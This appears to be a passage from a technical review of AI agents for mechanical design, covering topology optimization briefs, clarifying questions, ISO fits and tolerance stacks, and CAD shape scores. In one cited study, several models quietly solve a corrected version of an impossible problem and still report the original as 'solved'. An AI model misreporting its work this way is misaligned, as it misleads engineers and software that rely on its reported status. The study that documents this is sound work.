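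For each brief, Yang and Wang stored an intended specification and any alternatives they considered acceptable. A program converted the agent's specification to the same units, built both versions on the same mesh and compared them. An answer counted as right if the two matched, or if the agent refused one of the three impossible briefs. A complete specification that didn't match counted as wrong but delivered.

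The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in three set-ups. With text only, it wrote the specification directly and could refuse. With geometry tools, it built the specification step by step, checked it against the rules and looked at a picture of it, but had to choose a reasonable value for anything missing. In the third, it had the same tools and could also ask questions.

| Set-up | Right, fully stated (of 40) | Right, fact missing (of 7) | Right, impossible (of 3) | Right in total | Wrong but delivered |
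|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 33 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 1 |
| Geometry tools | 39 | 2 | 3 | 44 | 6 |
| Geometry tools and questions | 40 | 7 | 3 | 50 | 0 |

### Fewer failures, but harder to see

The tools raised the score by seven but made failures harder to notice. In 12 of the 13 text-only failures, the model produced an invalid specification or refused the job, so an engineer would have known something was wrong. With the tools, all six failures were complete specifications that passed every rule.

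Part of this comes from the instructions, which told the agent to make assumptions when it had tools. The agent listed its assumptions at the end of every job, whether or not the specification was correct, so the presence of a list did not indicate an error.

Much of the gain came from correcting format errors and had little to do with geometry. Text-only specifications often contained impossible shapes, such as a zero-length cylinder to represent a washer. When Yang and Wang returned only the format errors to the model and allowed up to two retries, it got 42 briefs right, just two fewer than with the full set of tools, and delivered four wrong specifications.

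Five of the six wrong specifications came from guessing a missing fact. The worst was for a gearbox bracket with a square end, 80 mm on each side. The brief calls for a torque of 40 newton-metres through two lugs, one at the top edge and one at the bottom, but doesn't say which way is up. In the intended design the lug centres are 64 mm apart, so each lug carries

40 N·m ÷ 0.064 m = 625 N.

The agent chose the wrong axis, so the optimizer put material where the intended forces didn't act. Under those forces, the bracket had effectively no load path and was around 100 million times more flexible than the intended design. The exact figure means little because it depends on the tiny artificial stiffness assigned to empty space, but a real bracket of this shape could not carry the intended load.

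Another misreading, apparently of the sensor arm, made the structure 164% more flexible. Three other designs used 3–10% more material than intended, two because the agent added solid regions and one because it made a required clearance too small. These three were also 0.7–2.5% stiffer than intended, so the errors would have looked like improvements if only stiffness had been scored.

The pump bracket shows a different weakness in such scores. The agent guessed the pump's weight wrong, but the bracket's shape hardly changed. With one load and a linear model, doubling the force quadruples the compliance of every possible design, so the stiffest design stays the same. The weight would matter a great deal in a strength check, but AgenticTO doesn't include one.

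The sixth wrong specification came from a fully stated brief for a television bracket. The agent added solid bosses around the wall screws, which nobody had requested. An engineer might well want bosses there, but they use material, and the brief had already fixed how much was available.

### What the questions cost

When the agent could ask for clarification, it had to offer two to four specific interpretations. A script then picked the one that matched the stored answer. This fixed all six errors and introduced no new ones.

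This took the 59 questions mentioned earlier, 45 of which were about 26 of the 40 complete briefs. By the earlier rule for when to ask, asking this many questions is worthwhile if a question costs two euros and a wrong part costs 400. It seems less worthwhile if the engineer gets tired of confirming what the brief already says and starts approving options without reading them.

Yang and Wang tried to reduce the burden by having the agent label every item in the specification as stated, derived or assumed. In the run where the agent asked no questions, all eight wrong specifications had an "assumed" label on an item that was wrong. But 25 of the 39 correct specifications also had "assumed" labels, even ignoring those on material properties. An engineer would have had to review 33 of the 47 specifications to catch the eight errors.

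Yang and Wang then let the agent ask only about items it had labelled as assumed. The number of questions fell to six, none of them about a complete brief, and the agent got 47 of the 50 briefs right. In the three failures, the agent labelled the faulty item as assumed but didn't ask about it. A stricter system could refuse to run the solver until someone has confirmed every assumption that changes the design, but they haven't tested this.

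Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the second provider's model, had the same tools but asked only seven questions, none about a complete brief, and got 46 briefs right. In two of its four wrong specifications, it guessed loads that it could have settled by asking.

The other two were unit errors. The model used kilonewtons and millimetres but left the material's stiffness in megapascals, which made the material 1,000 times too stiff. Steel, for example, has a stiffness of about 210 kilonewtons per square millimetre, but the specification contained 210,000. The optimized shape would be the same, but the predicted deflection would be 1,000 times too small. A clarifying question is unlikely to prevent such an error, because nothing would prompt the model to check the number.

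Checking whether the stiffness was plausible for any real material would have exposed both errors, but this check can miss large errors. When Yang and Wang divided the stiffness by 1,000 in 47 correct specifications, an accepted range of 0.1 to 1,000 gigapascals would have flagged only 14 of them. Steel, for example, would pass because a thousandth of its real stiffness is still about that of a soft plastic.

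### Faults the rules missed

To test the rules directly, Yang and Wang took the 47 solvable reference specifications and added one fault at a time.

| Added fault | Type | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| All loads set to zero | Breaks a rule | 47 of 47 |
| Supports reduced to one that holds in one direction | Breaks a rule | 47 of 47 |
| Load moved onto a fixed support | Breaks a rule | 43 of 46 |
| Load moved inside an empty region | Breaks a rule | 8 of 8 |
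| Forces reversed | Changes intent | 0 of 47 |
| Forces multiplied by 1,000 | Changes intent | 0 of 47 |
| Material fraction changed | Changes intent | 0 of 47 |
| Solid pad added in the centre | Changes intent | 6 of 47 |
| Support moved to the opposite face | Changes intent | 15 of 38 |

The rules caught 145 of the 148 faults they were written to catch, but only 21 of the 226 that changed the intended problem. The second figure slightly understates how well the rules did, because it includes faults that reversed or scaled all the forces. Those changes don't affect the optimized shape, for the same reason that the pump's weight didn't. Without those two kinds of fault, the rules caught 21 of 132, or 16%. They caught those 21 only because the faults happened to break some other rule. For instance, the solid pad sometimes overlapped a region that had to stay empty.

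In the main tests, the rules made no measurable difference. Blocking errors appeared only on the three impossible briefs, and the agent refused all three even without feedback from the rules. It never repaired a specification in response to a blocking error.

Three briefs are too few to show that a model can do without such rules. A separate study, *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), tested 14 models on 30 mechanics problems, each in a solvable version and an impossible one. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved". Software that reads only the reported status would pass the result on as a success.

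### How much weight the scores can bear

The perfect score depends on a script that answered the agent's questions from stored facts. When none of the agent's options was right, the script supplied the correct facts anyway, so even a poor question could get a perfect answer. Yang and Wang call the result an upper bound. They didn't check how many of the 45 questions on complete briefs were already answered in the brief.

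The differences between set-ups are also small. Compared with text only, the tools fixed eight briefs and broke one. If the two set-ups were equally good, each of those nine changes would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹ ≈ 0.039.

With questions, the agent corrected its answers on six briefs and made no new errors. If questions had no effect, the probability of all six changes going the same way would be 2 ÷ 2⁶, or about 0.031. One changed verdict could push this above the usual threshold of 0.05. When Yang and Wang repeated the test with tools but no questions, the agent got 42 right instead of 44.

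Wang reviewed 41 specifications that matched no stored answer and accepted 19. Yang then judged the same 41 without seeing Wang's verdicts or which model had produced each specification, and agreed with Wang on 33. Some of the eight disagreements were about square support patches that stood in for round washers. A square as wide as the washer has 27% more area, which Yang considered too much.

Yang also accepted the television bracket with the added bosses. If that answer counts as correct, questions fixed only five briefs, the probability rises to 0.063, and every remaining failure with tools came from a brief with a missing fact. No engineer outside the team has judged the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 also drafted the briefs and their intended specifications, which may have helped it in the comparison with GPT-6.1-Sol.

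AgenticTO is also limited to one load case. In nine briefs, the stored answer combines several force components into a single load. One motor mount, for example, carries 2 kilonewtons downward and 0.8 kilonewtons sideways from belt tension. Yang and Wang treat these as acting together, but an engineer might also want the mount to work with the belt removed, which would require a second load case. Leaving out these nine briefs doesn't change the pattern, with 32, 36 and 41 of the remaining 41 right.

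The forty complete briefs are complete only for a stiffness calculation. The television bracket must carry 400 newtons downward and 50 newtons away from the wall, but the stored answer doesn't mention a child hanging from the screen. The scripted reply about the pump is that only its weight acts on the bracket, although real pumps vibrate. The fifty right answers therefore show that an agent can recover one or two facts that somebody deliberately removed, which is much easier than finding a requirement nobody thought of.

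### Confirming, filling in and labelling

Other systems divide the work between agent and engineer differently. In TO-Master, built by Lin and colleagues, the user must confirm the supports and loads before optimization starts. The software draws them on the mesh and reports any region that selects no part of it. For mechanical problems, it also analyses the design space filled completely with material. If that solid block barely moves, the load may be ineffective or the supports wrong. The agent pauses if any tool returns a warning.

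Confirmation suits errors that a picture can show, and the gearbox agent's wrong axis is probably one of them. AgenticTO provides some evidence for this. In one version, a second model compared pictures of the specification with the brief. This check corrected a gearbox error by Claude Opus 5.5 and raised that model's score from 46 to 47.

Numbers are harder to check this way. One of TO-Master's test prompts describes a bridge with a "downward pressure of 1000" and gives neither a unit nor a material. The software used its default stiffness of 70 gigapascals, typical of aluminium, and its solver doesn't convert units. Arrows on a picture would look the same whether the pressure was 1,000 pascals or 1,000 kilopascals, and they would look complete even if the user had forgotten to include wind loads.

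*Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (Park and Chung, 2026) describes TopOptAgents, which lets the engineer comment only once there is a result. The framework divides the work among several agents. One writes the specification and fills in missing numerical values from standard practice. A second finds and fills remaining gaps, and may replace a load at a single point with one spread over a small area to avoid numerical trouble. Other agents write and run the code. A final agent examines the result and sends the job back if, for example, the design has disconnected parts or doesn't match the request.

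Park and Chung compared this system with a single attempt by GPT-5.4 Thinking, ten times on each of three textbook problems. On a beam loaded in an unusual place, the success rate rose from 80% to 100%. On an L-shaped beam designed for low stress, it rose from 10% to 80%, with up to 12 rounds of revision. Repeated checking helps an agent finish a difficult calculation, but a single attempt is a weak baseline for a system that can try again.

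The test provides little evidence of whether the agents filled in the right values. A run was successful if it produced a valid design consistent with the request, and a guess about something the request omits is always consistent with it. An agent can reasonably take a filter radius from standard practice, but not the weight of a particular pump.

*Agent4FreeFem* (Cui, Gong and Zhu, 2026) lets the model fill gaps in the engineer's description. The system marks every value as "extracted" from the description or "designed" by the model, and it requires a short reason for each designed value. No later step may change an extracted value. This would prevent errors such as an agent quietly altering the material fraction to get a better-looking structure. If the system can't repair a faulty specification within a set number of attempts, it sets the case aside for a person.

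All 2,050 solver runs passed the system's runtime checks, which test whether the program works but not whether the designed values suit the engineer. Experience with AgenticTO's labels suggests that a reviewer would find many designed values but few clues about which are wrong.

### Asking only when the answer changes the design

A label shows that a value is a guess, but an engineer also needs to know whether a different value would matter. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Consequence-guided clarification*, calculate this. They start with a list of possible readings of an incomplete problem and optimize a design for each one. Then they test each design under the other readings. The loss of a design *d* under a reading *t* is

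loss = C_t(d) ÷ V_t − 1,

where C_t(d) is the compliance of the design under that reading and V_t is the lowest compliance found for it. If some design has a loss of no more than 5% under every reading that is still possible, the software accepts it without asking anything. Otherwise it considers the worst answer to each possible question and asks the one that would leave the smallest loss.

An example with two springs shows why the designs have to be tested against each other. The springs share one unit of material. The first gets *x* and the second 1 − *x*, and their stiffnesses are *x*³ and (1 − *x*)³. The forces on them are θ² and (1 − θ)², where θ is the missing fact. The compliance is

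C = θ⁴ ÷ x³ + (1 − θ)⁴ ÷ (1 − x)³.

The best choice is always *x* = θ, which gives a compliance of exactly 1. Judged by the best result for each reading, θ seems not to matter. But suppose the tool guesses 0.5 and the true value is 0.2. Then

C = 0.0016 ÷ 0.125 + 0.4096 ÷ 0.125 ≈ 3.29,

so the design is more than three times as flexible as it should be.

Yang and Wang tried the method on 36 problems from research papers whose descriptions were ambiguous, with 134 possible readings in total. In 26 of the problems, the design for the most obvious reading failed under at least one other reading. In one problem, both the height and the width of the load were unclear. The software asked only about the height, because that answer left a loss below 0.1%, while asking about the width would have left a worst-case loss of 671%.

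Across all 134 readings, asking about every open detail took 188 questions, and the new method took 105. A simpler version, which tested only the default design and asked its questions in a fixed order, took 117, so it achieved most of the saving. Choosing the best question first saved nothing on this set, mainly because few problems had more than one open detail.

Each question the method avoided required about 170 seconds of extra optimization for two-dimensional problems and 39 minutes for three-dimensional ones. If an engineer is available to answer, asking is usually more efficient. The method is more useful when the answer would require a measurement or a specialist, or when nobody can answer.

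A small change to the design can sometimes make the question unnecessary. In a flat cantilever designed for a load at mid-height, moving the load partway down the end face multiplied the compliance by about 2,000, because the force acted on empty space. When Yang and Wang kept a thin solid strip along the loaded end, the same move raised the compliance by only 4%. The bosses that AgenticTO's agent added to the television bracket may have offered similar protection, though nobody tested that.

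The results are limited because a script again gave perfect answers and the team developed the method on the same problems it used for testing. Some decisions also depended on the mesh. In one case, refining the mesh increased the worst loss from about 1% to 13%.

The method also misses anything that doesn't affect relative stiffness. The loss from guessing the pump's weight would be zero, so the software would never ask about it on these grounds. Yang and Wang noticed the same problem with reversed loads, and their software always asks for a load's direction and the amount of material if these are missing. A version that measured stress or buckling could find more of the questions that matter, but would need even more computing.

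Finally, somebody has to write the list of readings. In a control test, a design passed under every reading on its list but failed badly under one just outside it.

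## Inferring tolerances

Omitting a tolerance doesn't change the shape of a part in the CAD model, whereas omitting a load can. If an engineer asks for "a 20 mm hole for a 20 mm shaft", any CAD program can draw both parts, and their surfaces coincide on the screen. But no manufactured hole or shaft measures exactly 20 mm, so someone has to decide how far each may deviate and in which direction.

Engineers usually specify how a shaft fits in a hole with a code from the ISO system of fits. A capital letter places the range of permitted hole sizes relative to the nominal diameter, here 20 mm. A small letter does the same for the shaft, and the number after each letter sets the width of the range. An H7 hole may measure 20.000 to 20.021 mm. A g6 shaft measures 19.980 to 19.993 mm, which leaves 7 to 41 micrometres of clearance, so the shaft can turn. A p6 shaft measures 20.022 to 20.035 mm. It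 is 1 to 35 micrometres too big for the hole, so a press has to force it in, and the hole then grips it. Both pairs have the same nominal geometry, so a tool given only the shape has no basis for choosing between them.

Knowing what the joint does narrows the choice of tolerance but may not settle it. *Unified Embodiment Description for functional evaluation of used components in circular manufacturing* (2026) compares spindle shafts from five manufacturers, each running in a needle roller bearing. Only one manufacturer followed the bearing standard for the shaft's size. Three others chose different sizes that still left clearance, and the fifth made its shaft so large that the joint could come out either loose or tight.

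### Positions, datums and default notes

Tolerances apply to more than size. Automation Technology's *Geometric Dimensioning and Tolerancing* lists five kinds of geometric tolerance: form, orientation, location, profile and runout. Form covers faults such as a bent shaft, orientation covers faults such as a face that isn't square to its neighbour, and location covers faults such as a hole in the wrong place. Profile limits variation in the outline of a surface, and runout limits how much the surface wobbles as the part turns.

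Most of these tolerances need a datum, a feature of the part that the inspector measures from. Suppose the left edge of a plate leans inward by 0.2 mm over a height of 100 mm, and a hole lies 80 mm up. If the inspector squares the plate on its bottom edge and measures horizontally from the lower left corner, the hole is 50.00 mm away. If the inspector squares the plate on its left edge and measures from that edge, the hole is 49.84 mm away. If the specified distance is 50 mm with a tolerance of 0.1 mm, the hole passes the first inspection but fails the second. The right datum is normally the edge that locates the plate in the finished product, which a model of the plate alone doesn't show.

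A general note on the drawing, often a reference to the standard ISO 2768, usually sets the tolerance for dimensions that have none of their own. DIN's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2026) describes the final draft of a new edition, with tolerance classes for sizes from 0.5 to 4,000 mm. In the 1989 edition, the medium class allows 0.2 mm either way on a 20 mm dimension, so a 20 mm shaft in a 20 mm hole could have anything from 0.4 mm of clearance to 0.4 mm of interference. A tool that adds this note therefore gives every dimension a tolerance without determining whether the shaft fits loosely or tightly.

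### How small errors add up

Tolerances also interact across parts. Suppose four parts, each 25 mm long, sit end to end in a housing 100.3 mm long, and every dimension may vary by 0.1 mm. The nominal gap is 0.3 mm. In the worst case, all five errors push the same way:

0.3 ± 5 × 0.1, or −0.2 to 0.8 mm.

A negative gap means that the parts don't fit. But five extreme errors in the same direction are unlikely, so engineers often combine them by root-sum-square instead:

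0.3 ± √(5 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.3 ± 0.22, or about 0.08 to 0.52 mm.

Wevolver's *Tolerance Stack Up Analysis* points out that each method has its own assumptions. Root-sum-square assumes that the errors are independent and centred on the nominal size. If the errors are also normally distributed and 0.1 mm is three standard deviations for each dimension, the parts fail to fit about once in 35,000 assemblies.

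Now suppose a badly set machine cuts all four parts 0.05 mm too long on average, with a variation of only 0.05 mm around that average. Practically every part still passes inspection, but about 1.7% of the assemblies don't fit together, roughly 600 times as many as before. Wevolver describes inflation factors and mean-shift models that correct for this kind of error, but using them requires knowing how the machine behaves.

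The same calculation can be reversed to find the tolerance for each part. To guarantee that the parts always fit, an engineer would have to hold each dimension to 0.3 ÷ 5 = 0.06 mm. The root-sum-square method gives a looser tolerance of 0.3 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.13 mm, which is cheaper to make. The choice depends partly on the consequences of a misfit. The looser tolerance is fine if an assembler can swap one part for another. The choice also depends on whether a gap of 0.8 mm would rattle. A design tool can't determine either of these from the geometry of the five parts.

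### Reading tolerances off a drawing

AI research on tolerances covers three tasks that people often confuse: reading tolerances an engineer has already chosen, predicting whether a shop can meet them, and choosing tolerances. In industry, different people do these tasks. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *ISO GPS specifications*, the designer translates the expected functions into tolerances, the methods department finds a process that can meet them, and the measurement department checks the result.

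Much research has examined how AI tools read tolerances from drawings. For *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Model for Automated Engineering Drawing Information Extraction*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 400 drawings on which experts had labelled every geometric tolerance, its value and its datums. They fine-tuned Florence-2, a small open model with 0.23 billion parameters, and counted an entry as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

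The best version of Florence-2 found 51% of the entries, and 77% of what it reported was right. Without fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 25% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. Florence-2's lead also depended on asking it four different questions about each drawing. With one question, it found only 32%. It did worse on more crowded drawings, which are the ones people most want help with. All these models are old, and current ones would probably do much better.

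A manufacturer also needs to know which feature each tolerance belongs to. In *Context-Aware Mapping of 2D Drawing Annotations to 3D CAD Features*, Khana, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a language model to help match the tolerances, datums and surface requirements on a drawing to the holes and faces of the 3D model.

Even ordinary dimensions cause errors where parts meet. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra turned eight sets of drawings into solid models, three of which had several parts meant to fit together. One of the three assembled properly, and another had overlapping parts. The third could not be assembled because it had missing structures and wrong dimensions, although GPT-6 Astra did not have to infer those dimensions because they were on the drawings.

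Benchmarks for reading drawings deliberately exclude inference. The prompt in *LED-BENCH* (2026), a test on large-format drawings, instructs the model: "Do not use external standards or assumptions to fill missing information." This suits a reading test, but an engineer who sees a reference to ISO 2768 has to look up the tolerance in the standard. The model can also label a question as ambiguous or the drawing as insufficient, but doing so doesn't affect its score. *MechVQA* (2026) goes further by separating the reading of tolerances from calculations along a chain of dimensions, such as the gap in the housing, and from judgments about whether a drawing is correct.

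Beary (2026), in *Why Most Engineering Drawing AI Tools Fail at GD&T*, argues that most tools recognise the symbols but struggle with datum choice and the assembly's function. He teaches and sells training in GD&T, and the article appeared on a software vendor's site, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the published tests fit his description. Chen and Cheng, in *AI-assisted auditing review of mechanical engineering drawings*, also find that work on checking tolerances and assembly requirements remains fragmented.

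### Predicting whether a shop can make the part

A model can take the tolerances as given and predict whether a part can be made. Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*, generated 300,000 rectangular blocks: 100,000 with a drilled hole, 100,000 with a milled pocket and 100,000 with both. They described each block by a row of numbers for its dimensions, feature positions, and upper and lower tolerances. This avoids the weaknesses of models that use a grid of small cubes, which blurs small holes even when the grid is fine and has no natural place for tolerances.

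A script then labelled each block using machining rules. For example, it rejected blocks with holes too deep for their diameter, or with pockets that no standard cutter was thin and long enough to machine. Half the blocks were so close to the limits of these rules that a slight change in a dimension or tolerance could reverse the label.

The model that did best, a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, passes each input through a learned curve and adds up the results, layer by layer. An engineer can plot the curves to see which dimensions are causing a rejection. Deylami and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen makeable block above a randomly chosen unmakeable one. The AUC was 0.992 for drilling, 0.984 for milling and 0.941 for the two combined, where the script had 252 possible reasons for rejection instead of 20.

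The model got these high scores by learning to reproduce a script that already gave the right answer for any such block, so it is more useful for its advice about what to change. In a case study, Deylami and colleagues revised a part that couldn't be made over several rounds until the model approved it, then machined it successfully.

Advice of this kind needs care when it concerns tolerances. Widening a tolerance usually makes a part easier to produce, but the model has no input for the shaft that goes in a hole. Changing a 20 mm H7 hole to 20 ± 0.2 mm would make it easier to machine but ruin the fit. GPSlife's *ISO GPS in training* says that tolerancing by people has also been heavily production-oriented, which can lead to parts that meet their specification but fail to do their job.

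### Choosing tolerances from function

To see what the choice involves, suppose the 20 mm shaft has to drive a steel hub by friction alone, with a torque of 40 newton-metres. The hub is 40 mm across and 20 mm wide, and the coefficient of friction is 0.15. The standard formula for the pressure in a pressed joint is

p = E δ (D² − d²) ÷ (2 d D²),

where *E* is the Young's modulus (200 GPa), δ the interference, *D* the hub's diameter and *d* the shaft's. One micrometre of interference gives a pressure of 3.75 MPa, and friction at that pressure carries about 7 newton-metres.

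The H7/p6 fit can have as little as 1 micrometre of interference, so its loosest pairs would slip at less than a fifth of the required torque. An r6 shaft has at least 7 micrometres, enough to carry 49 newton-metres, but surface roughness can take up much of that interference. An s6 shaft has at least 14 micrometres, enough to carry 99 newton-metres, but it can have as much as 48, which puts the inside of the hub under about 300 MPa of tensile stress, enough to permanently deform ordinary mild steel. The designer then has to pick a stronger steel, a wider hub or a key. The phrase "a 20 mm hole for a 20 mm shaft" contains none of the facts behind this decision.

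There is very little research on automating such choices. Only two of the 114 publications that Afifi and colleagues reviewed dealt with tolerancing, and both concerned analysis and prediction. One calculated how the tolerances of a bearing seat affect the bearing's clearance and fatigue life. Analysis means working out the consequences of tolerances that someone has already proposed, as in the housing example.

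More recent work has mostly continued in that direction. FAU's *Publication of Papers from the 2026 Conference on Computer-Aided Tolerancing* (2026) reports on a neural network with built-in physical equations that makes tolerance analysis much faster at similar accuracy. Faster analysis would help a tool compare thousands of candidate tolerances, but the tool would still need information about what the gap is for. *Tolerancing in the Context of Industry 5.0* (Götz and Homri, 2026) describes a broader move towards computer-aided methods that use data from manufacturing and inspection.

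Most systems that try to choose datums and tolerances use explicit rules. Fu, Kong and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-graph based Method for Datum Reference Frame Reasoning*, use a network of recorded engineering knowledge to propose datums for non-standard parts. Standard parts such as shafts and gears already have a formal procedure, but designers still choose the datums for other parts mainly by hand. *A Tolerance Specification Automatic Design Method for Screening Geometric Tolerance Types* notes that rule-based tools recommend every type of tolerance that suits a feature, which leaves the designer with a long list to prune. It shortens the list by comparing the movements that each type restricts. Neither method derives a tolerance value from a functional requirement, such as a required torque or a limit on rattle.

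Language models have come closest to inferring tolerances in work on assemblies. In *ASSEMCAD* (2026), a language model reads a description of a product and writes a specification that lists the parts, the points where they attach and an engineering reason for each connection. A reason such as "the shaft turns in the hub" is what an engineer needs to choose between a g6 shaft and a p6 one, so the specification would be a natural place to choose a fit. There seem to be no published tests yet of a language model that sets tolerances from an assembly's function.

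Existing tests mostly specify tolerances instead of making the model infer them. The *Pin-in-hole, H7/g6 sliding fit* task in Evals for AI CADs asks for a 10 mm pin and states both the fit and the required clearance, 0.005 to 0.029 mm. It catches the mistake of modelling the pin at exactly 10 mm, which would leave no clearance in the smallest permitted hole. But the tool only has to apply the specified fit, so the task doesn't test whether it can choose one.

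The MUSE benchmark by Dong and colleagues also supplies the intended clearances, then measures them in the rectangular joints of the generated designs. GPT-6 Astra was off by 0.33 mm on average, about ten times the range of clearances in the H7/g6 fit. This comparison is a little harsh because many of the designs are items such as chairs and tables, where joints can be looser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a smaller average error, 0.24 mm, but passed all the checks on only 8% of the designs. The average includes only joints that the checking program could find and measure, and a weak model probably produces few of those except the easy ones.

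A better test would give a tool the same hole and shaft twice, once where the shaft has to turn in the hole and once where it has to carry a torque. The tester could then calculate whether the loosest and tightest pairs permitted by the tool's tolerances both work. Several fits would correctly pass, but a tool that ignored the shaft's function would fail in at least one of the two cases.

### Why shape scores miss these errors

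The usual scores for generated CAD models would not reveal any of this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DrawScore*, explain why with a formula that covers most of them:

D = (1 ÷ μ(X)) ∫ ρ(d(x, Y)) dμ(x)

*X* is the correct model, treated as a volume, a surface or a set of lines, and μ(X) is its total volume, area or length. For each point *x* in *X*, d(x, Y) is the distance to the generated model *Y*, and ρ turns that distance into a penalty. The score averages this penalty over the whole part, so a small feature contributes little to it.

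How little a small error changes a score depends on which score is used. If the error shrinks to half its size in every dimension, the volume it affects falls to an eighth and the surface to a quarter. The Chamfer distance averages distances over the surface, and those distances also halve.

| Score | What it compares | Effect on the score when an error is half as big |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (intersection over union) | Volume | 1/8 |
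| Chamfer distance | Distances between surfaces | 1/8 |
| Surface F-score | Share of the surface within a set distance | 1/4 |
| DrawScore | Lines in three drawing views | 1/2 |

Chen and colleagues confirmed these rates by filling in blind holes of various sizes. Their measure, DrawScore, projects both models into front, top and right views, as on an engineering drawing, and compares the visible and hidden lines. It keeps the lowest of the three scores because an average would understate some errors. For example, if a tool makes a square hole instead of a round one of the same width, the two models still match in two of the three views.

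In one test, the bolt holes of a part were moved by 0.9 mm. The surface F-score stayed at 100% because it doesn't count deviations smaller than 0.5% of the part's diagonal. DrawScore fell to 95.94%. A 6 mm bolt in the usual 6.6 mm hole has 0.3 mm of room on each side, so a hole 0.9 mm out of place wouldn't line up with the thread the bolt screws into.

Errors like this are common in the output of real tools. Chen and colleagues scored 1,188 valid models from six combinations of language model and agent software. Of these, 1,007 had an overlap of at least 0.95, but 18.9% of that group had a DrawScore below 0.95. Only 1.2% of the models with a DrawScore of at least 0.95 had an overlap below 0.95.

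DrawScore was less impressive as a training reward. A small model trained on it reached a DrawScore of 0.272, while the same model trained on overlap reached 0.263 and did better on validity and overlap. DrawScore also works poorly for stepped bores and internal cavities, which appear in the three views only as overlapping hidden lines. Chen and colleagues suggest adding section views but haven't tested this.

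Even a more sensitive shape score can't detect a wrong fit. Suppose a tool models a shaft with a nominal diameter of 20 mm and a length of 100 mm at the middle of the p6 range when it should have used g6. The diameters differ by 0.042 mm, and the two shafts overlap by 99.6%. The match would score above 99.9% under DrawScore's published formula, because the surface moves by only 0.021 mm and the score's tolerance for a part this size is about 0.5 mm. Most designers would model both shafts at exactly 20 mm and write the fit on the drawing as a label, so the two shapes would be identical and every score in the table would be perfect.

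## Inferring what a part is for

A shaft that has to turn in its hole needs a different fit from one that has to grip. Design researchers call a part's purpose its function. They distinguish this from its behaviour, which is what it physically does in use, and its structure, which is its shape and material. An engineer usually works from function to structure, but a text-to-CAD tool trained on finished models learns mostly from structure.

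One example of why this matters is the split lock washer, a ring of spring steel with one cut through it and the two ends twisted apart, like a single turn of a coil. It is meant to stop a nut from working loose when a machine vibrates. Tightening the nut flattens the washer, which pushes back. If the nut starts to unscrew, the washer's sharp ends dig into the nut and the surface below.

A copy of a split lock washer can pass a check for valid geometry and the right hole size but still not work. A flat ring with a slit has the correct diameters but doesn't act as a spring. A washer twisted the wrong way has the same dimensions, volume and weight as a correct one, but on an ordinary right-hand thread its ends slide past the nut instead of catching it. A correctly shaped washer made of soft steel would stay flat after the first tightening.

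A perfect copy of a lock washer may also be the wrong part. Fully tightening the bolt squashes the washer flat, and many engineers doubt that it locks anything after that. If the brief is to stop a nut from working loose, a nut with a nylon insert may work better, although it looks nothing like a lock washer.

### Commercial assistants

In *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot* (August 2026), the CAD journalist Ralph Grabowski tested AdamCAD, a commercial text-to-CAD tool that writes an OpenSCAD program and builds the part from it. He used a lock washer, which in his experience AI systems have trouble with. AdamCAD produced a correct one in about 40 seconds, with sliders for dimensions such as thickness.

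The result depended on which language model the tool used. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got the washer right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished sooner but got it wrong, and Grabowski gave up on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 after an hour. He made one attempt with each model, and all four now have successors. He doesn't describe the errors or mention the direction of the twist.

Grabowski also tried AI Advisor, an assistant in the CAD program Onshape that answers from Onshape's documentation. He selected a part in a demonstration assembly and asked how thick it should be. The right thickness depends on the part's function, especially the loads it carries. The assistant replied at length, recommending Onshape's Thickness Analysis tool and linking to a general video about new features. When he asked where to find the tool, he got another paragraph and a link to the help pages. These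 replies are safer than an invented thickness, but they don't answer his original question.

Grabowski did not test the two products with the boldest claims about function. Leo AI's maker advertises a model that applies physical and engineering constraints, and Bananaz's maker says its agent understands mechanical logic. Leo AI costs $99 upfront, and neither company responded to Grabowski's requests for access.

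Xometry, which sells manufacturing services, ran the same prompts through the free versions of seven text-to-CAD tools and judged on its company blog that five produced fairly accurate files. However, even an accurate file describes only a part's structure. *EngiWorld* (2026) tested how well general models operate professional engineering software. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.1 on the CAD tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42.6, while no other model scored above 26.2. No model scored above 12.5 on the 16 computer-aided manufacturing tasks.

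### Requests that state only a goal

People often describe a change to a part by its goal, such as "reduce the weight" or "improve manufacturability". In *LLM4CAD-Editor*, Sun and Sha (2026) trained a model to turn such requests into edits. They sorted instructions into three levels. A parameter-level instruction gives a number, an operation-level one names a CAD operation such as a fillet, and a functional one states only the goal.

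To train the model, Sun and Sha needed versions of parts before and after an edit, with an instruction for each pair. They made these pairs by randomly changing existing CAD programs. Some edits multiplied a number by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Others deleted an operation and everything that depended on it, and reversing these deletions gave examples of adding a feature. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, then compared the two versions and wrote instructions for the change. This produced 13,262 pairs and 35,139 instructions. Sun and Sha kept 3,000 of the instructions for testing and fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-32B on the rest.

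The goals in this data are therefore explanations invented after random edits. In one pair, the edit removed a cylindrical post, and the instruction described this as simplifying the base by removing a "secondary mounting stud", although no designer had decided that the part could do without it. The model can learn which edits usually go with which phrases, but the data doesn't show whether an edit achieves its stated goal.

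The results of Sun and Sha by level of instruction:

| Instruction | Valid programs | Overlap with the target shape | Operations to correct, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter | 96.3% | 0.935 | 0.18 |
| Operation | 93.3% | 0.871 | 0.58 |
| Functional | 90.9% | 0.708 | 2.86 |

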